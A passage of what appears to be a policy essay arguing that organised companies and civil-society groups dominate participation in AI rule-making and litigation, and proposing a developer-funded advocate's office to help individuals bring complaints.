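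Organised groups will also use any new route more than other people will. Taking part in the EU's code meant reading three long drafts and commenting on each within a few weeks, which is routine for a company with a policy department but very hard for a group of tenants. Large civil-society groups also have an advantage. Public Citizen can hire lawyers, and one of the lawyers for the November plaintiffs works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has also filed a brief in the dispute over AB 2013. These groups may represent many people's worries accurately, but nobody elected them, and their choice of lawsuits affects which harms a judge hears about.

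Closing the procedure would not solve this, because companies have other ways to influence officials and courts, as the challenge to AB 2013 shows. It would be fairer to fund help for the people who are missing from it. A levy on developers could pay for an advocate's office that helps individuals put their complaints into a usable form, much as a court may appoint a lawyer for a defendant who cannot afford one. The office would have to publish its reasons for accepting or refusing cases, since it too could end up deciding whose objections count.
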